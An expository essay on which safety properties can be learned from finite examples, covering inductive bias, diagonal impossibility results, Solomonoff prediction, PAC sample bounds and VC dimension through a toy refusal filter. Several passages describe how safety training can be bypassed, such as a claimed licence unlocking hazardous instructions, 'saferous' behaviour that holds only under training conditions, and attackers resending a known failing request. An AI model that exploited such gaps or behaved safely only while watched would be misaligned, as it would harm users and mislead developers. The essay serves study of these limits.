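# Which Safety-Relevant Properties Can Be Learned from Finite Training Examples, and the Limits of Inductive Learning

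## What does it mean to learn a property from finite examples?

Inductive learning is the step from particular examples to a general rule. Most present-day AI systems acquire their behaviour this way. Developers run a procedure that adjusts the system until its outputs fit a set of examples, then use the system on inputs that the examples did not include. Computability theory and learning theory both bear on when the step from examples to a rule can succeed. Computability theory deals with what any program can do, however long it runs, and learning theory deals with what a procedure can infer from data. Learning theory has a statistical tradition, which goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the late 1960s, and a non-statistical one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces to Hilary Putnam in 1963 and E. Mark Gold in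 1967.

Generalizing from examples matters for safety because nearly all the properties people want from an AI system apply to cases beyond the training examples. A developer can show a system ten thousand dangerous requests with the proper refusals, but the goal is for it to refuse the dangerous requests that users will send next year.

### Eight kinds of request

A *learner* is a procedure, such as a training run, that takes finitely many examples and returns a rule for all inputs. The *target* is the function, or the set of acceptable outputs, that the developer wants the learner to acquire. The *hypothesis class* is the set of rules that the developer assumes contains the target.

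Suppose a filter must answer or decline requests based on three yes/no features: whether the request concerns a hazardous substance, whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and whether the asker claims a professional licence. These features give $2^3 = 8$ kinds of request. The filter can answer or decline each kind, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The training data cover five of the eight kinds.

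| Hazardous substance | Step-by-step | Licence claimed | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | answer |
| yes | no | no | answer |
| no | yes | no | answer |
| yes | yes | no | decline |
| no | no | yes | answer |
| yes | no | yes | none |
| no | yes | yes | none |
| yes | yes | yes | none |

Of the 256 rules, $2^3 = 8$ fit all five labels, one for each combination of outputs on the last three rows. The bottom row is a request for hazardous instructions from someone who claims a licence. Four of the eight rules decline it and four answer it, so the examples alone give no reason to prefer either output. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove the general result by counting in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible outputs, exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions fit $m$ observations, and they split evenly over the possible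 outputs at every input not yet observed.

The learner must still return a rule. Its *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to return one rule rather than another when both fit the examples. One textbook algorithm returns the most specific combination of features that covers the positive examples. If "decline" is the positive class, there is only one example to cover, and the algorithm returns "hazardous, step-by-step, no licence claimed". Another, ID3, builds a decision tree by splitting on the most informative feature first. On these five examples it returns "hazardous and step-by-step" and leaves out the licence. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but when someone who claims a licence asks for hazardous step-by-step instructions, the first rule provides them and the second declines.

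Dietterich (1989), in *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, tested both algorithms and a small neural network on this space of three yes/no features. He ran each one on every possible target with every training set of a fixed size, and counted a target as learned if the algorithm reliably misclassified at most one of the eight inputs. Every algorithm learned only a very small fraction of the 256 targets. Dietterich concluded that although decision trees can represent any yes/no concept, ID3 can learn any such concept only if it sees all the possible examples. The algorithms are old, but the paper also gives an upper bound on how many targets any algorithm can learn, because a single guess can be close to only some of the rules that fit the data.

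Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to argue that experience cannot supply the bias, even though developers have seen many tasks on which simple rules generalised well. If each past task is one example, and the learner must predict which function comes next, then past tasks do not favour any possible next function over another. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each wired to compute one function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. A creature survives the day if its function is right on that day's input. After three days, the survivors are all right on three inputs. But if the original population was an even sample of all functions, only one in 19 survivors gets a new input right on the fourth day.

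Learning still often works in practice. A uniform distribution over all functions describes the world poorly, and a preference for simple rules evidently suits much of what people want machines to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues argue for a bias towards short programs, though they grant that the ideal version is incomputable and that several philosophers dispute its standing. But every guarantee about unseen inputs depends on an assumption about the target.

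A bias that suits most data may still not match what the developer intended. Ebtekar and colleagues coin the word "saferous" for behaviour that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, every example of safe behaviour is also an example of saferous behaviour. In the table, every labelled hazardous request for instructions lacks a licence claim, so the absence of a licence claim is such a condition. Ebtekar and colleagues say that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model past its safety training) fit the same description.

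Training a large language model repeats the inductive step several times. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is adjusted according to their scores, which may come from human ratings, often through a second model that imitates the raters, or from an automatic check such as running the code the model wrote. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) fits these stages into one framework, in which the label may be a token, a whole sequence or a reward, and each stage may have its own data and measure of error. Every stage uses finitely many examples, including reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts but each run scores only a finite number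 of them. The hypothesis class is the set of functions the network can express with some setting of its weights, and the inductive bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the method used to adjust them. Newer systems also use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, which the International AI Safety Report (2026) credits with significant gains in mathematics, coding and science. Those steps can help a system make better use of what it has learned, but they add no labelled examples of what its developers want.

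### Acquisition, recognition and verification

Whether a machine can "learn to be safe" is three questions. The first is *acquisition*, or whether the trained system comes to behave as its developers want. The second is *recognition*, or whether a judge, either a person or a classifier, can learn to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour on seeing it. The third is *verification*, or whether an observer can establish that the finished system has the property.

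We may be able to recognize a property that a model has not learned, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a few lines of code can detect a known password in a model's output, whether or not the model has learned to withhold it. Developers use this when they add monitors to a trained model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) says they combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. But the counting argument also applies to a judge that has to learn from examples. A classifier that has seen only the five labelled rows must choose among the same eight rules as the filter.

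A filter can also acquire a property without anyone verifying that it has. A filter that happens to follow the right rule out of the eight has the property, but an observer who has seen it handle only the five familiar kinds of request cannot tell. Here the observer can test the other three. With sixty features instead of three, there would be $2^{60}$ kinds of request, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 36,000 years. Verification is also possible without any learning. For example, a filter that declines every request is useless, but it provably never gives out hazardous instructions.

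### Four standards of success

"Learned" can mean at least four things, listed below in order of their usefulness to an engineer, which is not quite the order of their logical strength.

A learner is **correct in the limit** if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on a correct rule, even if it doesn't know that it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an ornithologist who conjectures that all ravens are black after seeing one black raven, and drops the conjecture only if a raven of another colour turns up. This method ends on the right answer whether or not all ravens are black. But if they are all black, the ornithologist can never be certain of it.

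If the filter now receives an endless stream of requests, with the right label after each, and remembers its corrections, it will err at most three more times, once for each unlabelled row. But those errors can come at any time. The first licensed request for hazardous instructions may arrive after ten million others, and the filter may have the wrong rule until then. The filter can know it has finished learning once it has seen all eight kinds of request, but a learner with unlimited possible inputs can't check them all. Even if we require only that the errors eventually stop, a diagonal argument shows that no computable learner can achieve this for every *total computable function*, meaning a function that some program computes, halting with an answer on every input.

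The weakness matters in practice for safety work. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves that a guarded predictor becomes safe in the limit of more computation, provided that its predictions become accurate and the ideal guardrail is adequate. The paper treats this result as a fallback. Training might produce dangerous predictors along the way, so the main theorem extends safety to every training step, but it requires a further structural assumption that some readers may not accept.

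**Correct on most inputs, with high probability.** Leslie Valiant introduced this standard, called *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), in 1984. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned rule errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn the same way as the training examples. The $\delta$ allows for the chance that the training examples are unrepresentative. Known formulas give the number of examples needed for a chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. This is the first of the standards to apply to the rule that the learner returns after a stated number of examples.

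The small case shows what the PAC guarantee tolerates. Suppose the five labelled kinds make up 97% of requests and the other three make up 1% each. Then all eight rules err on at most 3% of requests, so any of them satisfies a developer who asked for $\varepsilon = 5\%$. Suppose also that the target is "decline if hazardous and step-by-step". The most-specific rule is wrong on only one kind of request, so its error rate is 1%. Once users learn that claiming a licence works, that kind may grow to 30% of requests, and the error rate grows with it. Such a difference between the inputs in training and those in use is a *distribution shift*, and the PAC guarantee does not cover it.

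**Exact learning requires a rule to be correct on every input.** György and colleagues take the name from Dana Angluin's 1988 work. They measure the error at the worst single input instead of the average error over a distribution, and they note that this equals the worst average error over all possible input distributions. An exact learner therefore stays correct when the input distribution shifts, as long as the right answers stay the same. Of the eight rules in the small case, exactly one meets this standard, or a few more if the developer would accept either output on some row.

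György and colleagues want exactness for deductive reasoning, where clear rules fix which answers are correct. They concede that exactness cannot be achieved in general where only data define the solution, as in image recognition. Some safety-relevant properties have clear rules and others do not. A list of permissions defines what an agent may do, much as the rules of arithmetic define a sum, but "dangerous" has no such definition, and developers convey it largely by example.

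**Known to be correct on every input.** A learner can be correct on every input by luck. A bias towards short rules may pick the right one of the eight rules from five examples, but the filter's owner then has no more reason to trust it than if it had picked a wrong one. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) makes the general point that one finite check settles one instance, while a claim about all instances needs a derivation, which no finite record of instances supplies. With eight kinds of request, the derivation is trivial: the owner tests all eight and adds the premise that there are no others. Somebody still has to know the right output for the last three rows. When inputs are texts of any length, there are infinitely many to test, so the derivation has to rest on how the system is constructed.

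### Six properties

Six examples recur in discussions of AI safety, and they make quite different demands on a learner.

The property in the small case is *declining dangerous requests*. Each complete response is either acceptable or not, so if response length is limited, this is a *finite-horizon requirement*, meaning that whether it is met is settled within a fixed number of steps. The only difficulty is distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. *Admitting ignorance* looks similar, but the right response depends on the system's own knowledge. "I don't know" may be the correct label for one model and the wrong label for its successor, so examples made for one can't simply be reused for the other.

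*Never revealing a secret* and *staying within granted permissions* are *prohibitions*, requirements that something never happens. The verification literature calls these "safety properties", using "safety" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Like the claim that all ravens are black, they are refutable but not verifiable, in the encyclopedia's terms. One leak shows that a system has broken the requirement, but no number of conversations without a leak can show that it never will. A breach of permissions is easier to recognise than a leak, because a monitor can compare an action with a list of permissions, while a secret can leak through a paraphrase or a hint.

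*Eventually answering* is a *liveness requirement*: something must happen, with no deadline. The asymmetry is now reversed, because an answer shows that the system has met the requirement for that request, but silence so far never shows that it has failed. A property is *confirmable* when some procedure eventually accepts everything that has it and never accepts anything that lacks it. If the developer adds a deadline, say a thousand steps, the requirement becomes finite-horizon, and a test can show whether the system meets it.

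Unlike the other five properties, *pursuing the intended goal* concerns what produces the behaviour. Two systems with different goals may act alike in every observed situation. A hidden quantity is *identifiable* when different values of it would always produce different observations, and a goal may not be identifiable however much data there is. The encyclopedia reports a parallel from psychology. Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that no amount of evidence about stimuli and responses could distinguish between some possible architectures of the mind. Jeffrey Bub replied that year that complete behavioural evidence would suffice, given restrictive assumptions about how the parts of the mind connect.

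## Why can no learner acquire every computable function?

No program can learn every computable function from examples, even with unlimited data and time. The simplest version of the proof concerns a learner that predicts the next value in a sequence.

Let $L$ be a program that reads any finite list of 0s and 1s and always returns a guess, 0 or 1, at the next value. Define

$$f(n) = 1 - L\big(f(0), f(1), \dots, f(n-1)\big),$$

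so that $f(n)$ is the opposite of what $L$ predicts from all the earlier values. A program can compute $f$. It runs $L$ on the empty list and flips the guess to get $f(0)$, runs $L$ on the list containing only $f(0)$ and flips the guess to get $f(1)$, and carries on like this up to $f(n)$. Every step finishes because $L$ always answers. So $f$ is a total computable function, and $L$ predicts every one of its values wrongly.

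Suppose $L$ guesses whichever value has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie.

| $n$ | Values so far | Guess of $L$ | $f(n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence alternates forever, and the majority learner gets every value wrong. A learner that guesses 1 first and then always guesses the opposite of the last value gets every value right. But flipping this learner's guesses gives 0, 0, 0, …, which it gets entirely wrong and the majority learner predicts perfectly.

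Combining the two learners doesn't solve the problem, because the combination is itself a learner, and flipping its guesses produces a sequence it always gets wrong. For example, a third learner could run both and follow whichever has made fewer mistakes, preferring the majority learner when they are tied. It makes at most one mistake on either of the two sequences above. Flipping its guesses gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, which continues in alternating blocks of three. Most people would spot that pattern within a dozen values, but the combined learner gets every value wrong.

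Random guessing doesn't help either. Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that $f$ can take whichever value $L$ is less likely to guess, and a program can estimate which value that is by simulating $L$. The learner then does no better than chance.

### Learners that name a program

After each example in Gold's 1967 framework, the learner must guess a program that computes the target function, not just make a prediction. It may change its guess any number of times, as long as all its guesses are correct from some point on. Earlier guesses may be wrong, and some may run forever on some inputs. Gold proved that even with this leeway, no computable learner succeeds for every total computable function. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) starts from this result.

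The simple flip no longer works, because to contradict the learner's guess about $f(n)$ we would have to run the program it names on input $n$, and that program may run forever. We get around this by padding the sequence with 0s. Suppose we have chosen the first few values of $f$. Consider extending them with no 0s, one 0, two 0s and so on. The learner names a program after each extension, and we run all these programs in parallel, each on the position right after its own extension. As soon as one outputs a value, we add the matching number of 0s to $f$, followed by the opposite of that value. That program is now wrong about $f$, and we repeat the process from the longer list.

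If the search always ends, $f$ is a total computable function on which the learner outputs a wrong program infinitely often. If some search never ends, the learner never outputs a correct program for the sequence that continues with 0s forever, which is also computable. In both cases, the learner fails to learn a computable function.

### Putnam's universal learning machine

In 1963, Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic that would assign each hypothesis a degree of confirmation from the evidence. Putnam treated such a logic as the design for a "universal learning machine" that must meet two conditions. Its probabilities must be computable, and if the data follow a computable pattern, it must, from some point on, give the correct next value a probability above one half. No machine can meet both conditions, because for any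 machine with computable probabilities, a program can generate a sequence in which the machine never gives the correct next value a probability above one half.

Carnap replied that he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. This rules out Putnam's example, a law that makes exactly the prime-numbered positions red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam thought that scientists could establish it if it were true, and that an adequate account of their methods therefore had to allow for it. Carnap's restriction avoids the impossibility result only by narrowing the hypothesis class, as developers do when they choose what a system can represent.

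Putnam also claimed that ordinary scientific method escapes his argument. Scientists keep a list of the hypotheses that people have proposed, and use the earliest one that fits all the data. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, examines this claim, building on earlier criticism by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour. The method depends on a supply of hypotheses from outside. No program can generate a supply that contains every computable pattern, so a method with a complete supply relies on an *oracle*, an imagined source of answers that no program could produce. Carnap's machine could use the same source, since a Bayesian learner can give some initial probability to any hypothesis that someone supplies. So Putnam's contrast between the two methods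 fails, and his impossibility proof applies to both.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal predictor in 1964, apparently without knowing of Putnam's argument, and Leonid Levin gave it a secure mathematical basis in 1970. The predictor is defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program, with random bits as its input. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the computer's output begins with the string $x$. A program of $\ell$ bits appears at the start of the input with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs count for much more than long ones. After seeing $x$, the predictor assigns probability $Q(x1)/Q(x)$ to the next value being 1.

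Suppose a program of 1,000 bits generates the true sequence. Then $Q$ gives every opening stretch of that sequence a probability of at least $2^{-1000}$. Whenever the predictor favours the wrong value, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the true stretch falls by at least half. Because that probability can't fall below $2^{-1000}$, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes on an infinite sequence, without being told which program to look for. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives the general form of the result, which also covers random sources. If the learner starts with weight $w$ on the true hypothesis, its expected total error, suitably measured, is at most $\log(1/w)$.

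Since this predictor learns every computable sequence, the diagonal argument implies that no program can compute its predictions. Computing $Q(x)$ exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print $x$, and for some programs this never becomes clear, however long they run. A computer can approximate $Q(x)$ from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed $x$. The estimate never falls, but there is no way to tell how far below $Q(x)$ it still is.

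Sterkenburg asks whether being approximable from below is enough to count as a learning machine. The idea is attractive because the usual diagonal argument doesn't work on the class of all such measures. The processes behind them may never produce an answer, so there may be nothing to flip. Within this class, $Q$ does at least as well as every other member, up to a constant total loss. If the class contained every possible learning machine, $Q$ would be the best possible one.

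A prediction, however, is a ratio, $Q(x1)/Q(x)$. As the computer improves its estimates, the top and bottom both rise, so the ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg proves that the ratio cannot be approximable from below. Otherwise a program could print 0s until the predictor gave another 0 a probability above one half, then print a 1, and repeat this forever. The predictor would never learn this computable sequence, which contradicts the guarantee. A weaker standard requires only that the estimates eventually converge, not that they rise steadily. Solomonoff's predictions meet that standard, but the class of all predictors that meet it has no best member, because the diagonal argument works there too. Sterkenburg shows that the same problem recurs each time the standard is weakened further.

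Any version of Solomonoff's predictor that can be run is a computable learner, so there is a computable function $f$ that it can't learn. In practice, then, a bias towards short programs can make a learner very good but not universal.

### What a computable learner can still acquire

A computable learner can acquire every function in a class if some program can list the class. *Learning by enumeration* uses the first rule on the list that fits all the data so far. As Belot explains in *Mechanical Turkeys*, this works because the data eventually rule out every false rule that makes a wrong prediction, and only finitely many rules come before the true one. If the true rule is number $i$ on the list, the learner makes at most $i - 1$ mistakes.

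The list must consist of total functions, and a single program must be able to compute any value of any entry. No such list contains all the total computable functions. If one did, we could write the functions as the rows of a table and the inputs as its columns, then change every entry on the diagonal. The changed diagonal would be a total computable function that differs from every row. A list of all programs is easy to produce, but it includes programs that never return an output on some inputs, and no general procedure can remove exactly those programs.

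A known time limit solves this. Suppose the right output for an input of length $n$ can always be computed within $n^2$ steps. The learner can go through all programs, stopping each one after $n^2$ steps and counting its output as 0 if it hasn't finished. Every program on the new list produces an output for every input, and the list includes every function computable within the limit. By also going through all polynomial limits, the learner can cover every function computable in polynomial time. Papazov and Flammarion prove more generally that any class of functions defined by such limits is learnable in the limit from inputs and outputs alone. Belot reports a partial converse, proved by Lenore and Manuel Blum in 1975, that if a class of sequences fits inside a listable one, then a computer can, in a certain sense, produce all its members quickly.

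This matters for the safety properties in the previous section because a filter that must answer within a second on a given machine computes a function from a listable class. If some such filter makes every decision correctly, learning by enumeration will eventually find a correct rule. However, this guarantees correctness only in the limit, and searching through all programs in order would be far too slow to use.

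The number of mistakes need not grow as fast as the true rule's position on the list. Give rule $i$ the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, so that the weights add up to 1, and predict by weighted vote among the rules that still fit the data. Each mistake then removes at least half the remaining weight. If the millionth rule is the true one, the learner makes at most about 40 mistakes, while learning by enumeration might make 999,999. Legg and colleagues draw a similar contrast between averaging over all hypotheses, which has the logarithmic bound above, and following the single most probable one, for which their bound grows in proportion to $1/w$.

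Computable learners can also acquire some classes that do not fit inside any list a program can produce. Consider the functions whose first value is the code number of a program that computes the whole function. A learner can identify any of them by reading the first value, but no program that lists only total functions can include them all. Belot shows a similar gap for prediction, where many classes can be learned by some computable learner but not by any that works by enumeration. A computable Bayesian learner can match any of these more powerful learners on the sequences they predict successfully. But it cannot in general become highly confident in its own predictions, even as the data grow without limit, or use a prior that includes everything relevant it knows.

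An oracle that could determine whether any given program halts on any given input would remove the limit. Before each prediction, the learner could search a list of all programs for the first one that fits the data so far and halts on the next input. It would drop a faulty program once that program contradicted the data or would not halt on the next input, and it would never drop a correct one.

### What generality costs

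Simple learners can acquire some very complicated functions. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however long and irregular its beginning. Legg asks whether a simple predictor could learn *all* sequences up to a high level of complexity. He measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. The function $f$ that $L$ fails to learn is hardly more complex than $L$, because a program for $f$ needs only a copy of $L$ and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity of at least about $n$.

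That bound is close to exact. Legg describes a predictor of complexity roughly $n$ that learns every such sequence. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and uses those that keep producing output. It must have the number of programs that produce infinite sequences built in, so that it can stop running the others. No general method computes that number for every $n$. Legg's result therefore rules out a short algorithm that learns everything of moderate complexity. A trained network can contain billions of numbers that its developers didn't write, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from being a powerful predictor. In practice, much of this extra complexity comes from the training data.

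In their joint paper, Legg, Poland and Zeugmann also show that sufficiently powerful predictors cannot be proved to be that powerful. Suppose a consistent system of axioms can express the claim "this predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$". A short program could search the system's proofs and print the first predictor for which this claim is proved. Specifying $n$ takes only about $\log n$ bits, so the printed predictor would have a short description. But any predictor with this ability must have complexity of about $n$, which is a contradiction for large $n$. So beyond some $n$, suitable predictors exist, but the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is suitable. They estimate that this happens at an $n$ on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and computer.

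Learning all computable functions becomes possible if we accept a rule that is probably approximately correct. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, constructs a computable learner that meets the PAC standard for every computable yes/no classification, and that decides for itself when it has seen enough examples. It runs all programs in parallel and tests program $i$ on

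$$m(i) = \left\lceil \frac{2\ln i + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(\pi^2/6)}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

examples. The learner returns the first program to pass its test. Later programs face longer tests, so the chance that *any* bad program passes stays below $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$, the millionth program must get 623 examples right. This does not contradict the diagonal argument, because the learned rule may be wrong, or may even run for ever, on a small share of inputs.

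However, nobody can say in advance how many examples the learner will need. Soloveichik proves that for every computable learner of this sort there is a target such that, whatever number of examples we name, some distribution of inputs makes the learner draw more than that with high probability. At $\varepsilon = \delta = 5\%$, that probability can be made as close as we like to 80.5%. The target simulates the learner and outputs labels that are bad for it.

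The reason is computational rather than statistical. A correct program might come early in the list but run very slowly. Since the learner can't tell whether that program will finish, it has to start testing later ones, which takes more examples. With an oracle for halting, the learner would know which programs to wait for, and the number of examples would have a bound that depended only on the target, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Soloveichik also cites an earlier result by Daniil Ryabko that, for learners that do not choose the number of examples themselves, the number needed grows faster than any computable function of the target program's length.

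### Watching the computation

The results so far assume that the learner sees only inputs and outputs. Papazov and Flammarion argue that this is unusually poor evidence, since a teacher normally shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. They prove that every computable function becomes learnable in the limit when each example also includes information about the computation.

The learner doesn't need the oracle if it is given a rough upper limit on how many steps the computation took, even if the limit is off by an unknown constant factor. It can go through all pairs of a program and a constant, running each program for at most the given limit times the constant. If the program hasn't answered by then, the learner rejects the pair. This way, it never waits forever on a faulty program, and it never rejects a correct program paired with a large enough constant.

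Papazov and Flammarion also study learners that see the steps of a computation, which they compare to a student watching a teacher write on a blackboard. They cite evidence that language models reason more accurately when their training data or prompts include worked steps. But their positive results concern learning in the limit, which isn't guaranteed to be quick. They prove that even when the learner sees these steps, there isn't always a reasonably small set of examples from which it could identify the target function, even if a computer can evaluate that function in linear time.

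This kind of evidence is easier to get for some safety properties than for others. A developer can record every step of a permission check, but people who label a request as dangerous usually supply only the label. Any reasons they write down may not be the steps that led them to that label.

### Does the argument apply to language models?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, apply the diagonal argument to large language models. They treat a model as a total computable function from text to text, and assume that a function $f$ gives the only correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from $f$ on some input. They prove that for every computable model there is a computable $f$ such that, at every stage, the model's output is wrong on infinitely many inputs. They conclude that no one can eliminate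 hallucination, and that without external aids, language models "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making".

The theorem is sound, but the conclusion about safety does not follow from it. The theorem shows that for each model there is some function it fails to learn, but this need not be the function the developer wants it to learn. The majority learner's failure on 1, 0, 1, 0, …, for example, is no reason to expect it to fail on anything a user needs.

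Xu and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem, which this objection does not fully answer. For any list of models that a program can produce, there is a single function $f$ that every model on the list gets wrong on some inputs at every stage of training. The proof chooses the value of $f$ on the $i$th input to differ from the outputs of the first $i$ models. Such a list can include all models that run in polynomial time, so there is one function that none of them computes. But that function can't be computable in polynomial time, or a model computing it would be on the list. A password filter or a permission check runs quickly, so neither can be that function.

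Some of these examples show limits on computing rather than on learning. Listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least $2^n$ steps, because there are $2^n$ such strings. A polynomial-time model therefore cannot do it for large $n$, whether it is trained or programmed by hand.

Real inputs also have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a large enough lookup table could give the right answer to each. Learning every function on these inputs is therefore possible in principle. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ inputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. A function built to contradict the learner would still make it wrong the first time it met each one, and the learner would never get through them all. To dismiss this worry, we need a reason other than the finite number of inputs to think that the target is not built this way.

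Showing that training cannot secure a particular safety requirement takes an argument specific to that requirement. Some requirements need hardly any learning, as in the earlier example of the filter that declines everything. Others are impossible to meet, such as always predicting correctly whether a user-submitted program will ever delete a file, but this follows from the halting problem and applies to hand-written software as well.

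Xu and colleagues exempt systems with external aids, such as knowledge bases, programmed guardrails and human control, because these add information about $f$ beyond the training examples. The exemption is correct for an aid that depends on $f$, such as a database of correct answers. But a calculator or code interpreter works the same way whatever $f$ is, so a model combined with one is still a single computable learner, and the diagonal argument applies to it. Xu and colleagues make the same point about ensembles of models. Similarly, Putnam's scientists escaped the argument only when their hypotheses came from a source that no program could replace.

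A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. Xu and colleagues note that a model may say "I don't know" any number of times, and that one that never answers never hallucinates. Any answer a model gives to a question outside its training data is wrong for some $f$. A system could therefore avoid all such errors by answering only questions whose answers it has already seen, but then it would not generalise at all.

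Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the impossibility theorem but dispute its practical importance. An infinite set of inputs can have a very small total probability. For example, a model might be wrong on every input longer than a million characters, of which there are infinitely many, but only one request in a billion might be that long. The paper proves that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as we like. It concludes that when models hallucinate in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

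That reply rebuts the claim that computability theory explains the errors people see in practice, but it offers a safety engineer less reassurance than it may seem to. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about the correct answers, so by the counting argument from the previous section, "enough" data may require an example of nearly every input that is likely to occur. A low probability of error also doesn't protect against distribution shift, because an attacker who knows which rare request fails can send it every time.

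## How many examples are enough when learning is possible?

A developer can often work out in advance how many examples a learner needs to meet the PAC standard for a chosen error rate $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$. The simplest case is a finite hypothesis class $H$ that contains the target.

Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$. If the examples are independent, it fits all $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The class contains at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is no more than $\delta$ when

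$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With that many examples, the learner can return any rule that fits them all.

Suppose twenty yes/no settings determine how a filter behaves, so there are $2^{20}$ possible rules, or about a million. With $\delta = 0.01$, the numerator is $13.9 + 4.6 = 18.5$. The filter needs about 1,850 examples for an error rate of 1%, and about 18.5 million for one in a million. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples at the 1% level, but halving the error rate doubles the number of examples needed.

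Even the best learner needs many examples to guarantee a very low error rate. Suppose there are only two kinds of input, and the rarer kind makes up slightly more than one input in a million. Until the learner has seen the rarer kind, it can only guess the label, and a wrong guess puts its error rate above one in a million. To have a 99% chance of success whatever the label is, it needs roughly four million examples, even though the class contains only a handful of rules.

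The derivation assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution, and that later inputs come from the same one. The target must be in the class, every label must agree with the target, and the developer must choose the class before looking at the data. The learner must also be able to find a rule that fits the examples. The developer doesn't need to know the distribution or have a view about which rules are more plausible.

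Assuming that every label is correct is demanding at very low error rates, since few human labellers are right 999,999 times in a million. If some labels are wrong, or the target lies outside the class, there may be no rule that fits all the examples. The learner can then only pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on them, and the developer needs to know how far a rule's error rate on the examples may be from its true error rate. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, gives the standard bound. For $M$ rules and $N$ examples, the chance that these two rates differ by $\varepsilon$ or more for at least one rule is at most $2Me^{-2\varepsilon^2N}$. (Zhao also assumes that different rules err independently, but the bound holds without this.) For the million rules above, measuring every error rate to within one percentage point takes about 96,000 examples.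 Measuring them to within one in a million takes nearly ten trillion, though sharper inequalities need fewer when the best rule errs very rarely.

### Infinite classes and VC dimension

Many classes are infinite. For example, a filter might give each request a danger score and decline those above a threshold, which could be any number. The formula with $\ln|H|$ is useless for such a class. But most of these rules differ only on inputs that the data may never include, so the number of examples needed depends on how many ways the rules can label a given set of inputs.

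A class of rules *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible yes/no labelling of the set. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1. They can label any single request either way, but they cannot decline the lower-scoring of two requests and answer the higher-scoring one. Rules that decline one interval of scores have dimension 2. A class of $2^{20}$ rules has dimension at most 20, because shattering 21 inputs would take $2^{21}$ rules. If a class shatters sets of every size, its dimension is infinite. The rules "yes when $\sin(ax)$ is positive", with one rule for each $a$, have infinite VC dimension even though $a$ is the only adjustable number.

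In 1989, Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, a class of yes/no rules is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. If it is, the learner can simply return the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. The reason is that a class of dimension $d$ can label $N$ inputs in at most $N^d + 1$ ways, which for large $N$ is a tiny fraction of the $2^N$ possible labellings. In the version Zhao quotes, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate exceeds the error rate on the examples by at most

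$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{N}\ln\frac{4\,m_H(2N)}{\delta}},$$

where $m_H(2N)$ is the largest number of ways the class can label $2N$ inputs. For thresholds this number is $2N+1$, so a million examples and $\delta = 0.01$ give a margin of 1.3 percentage points.

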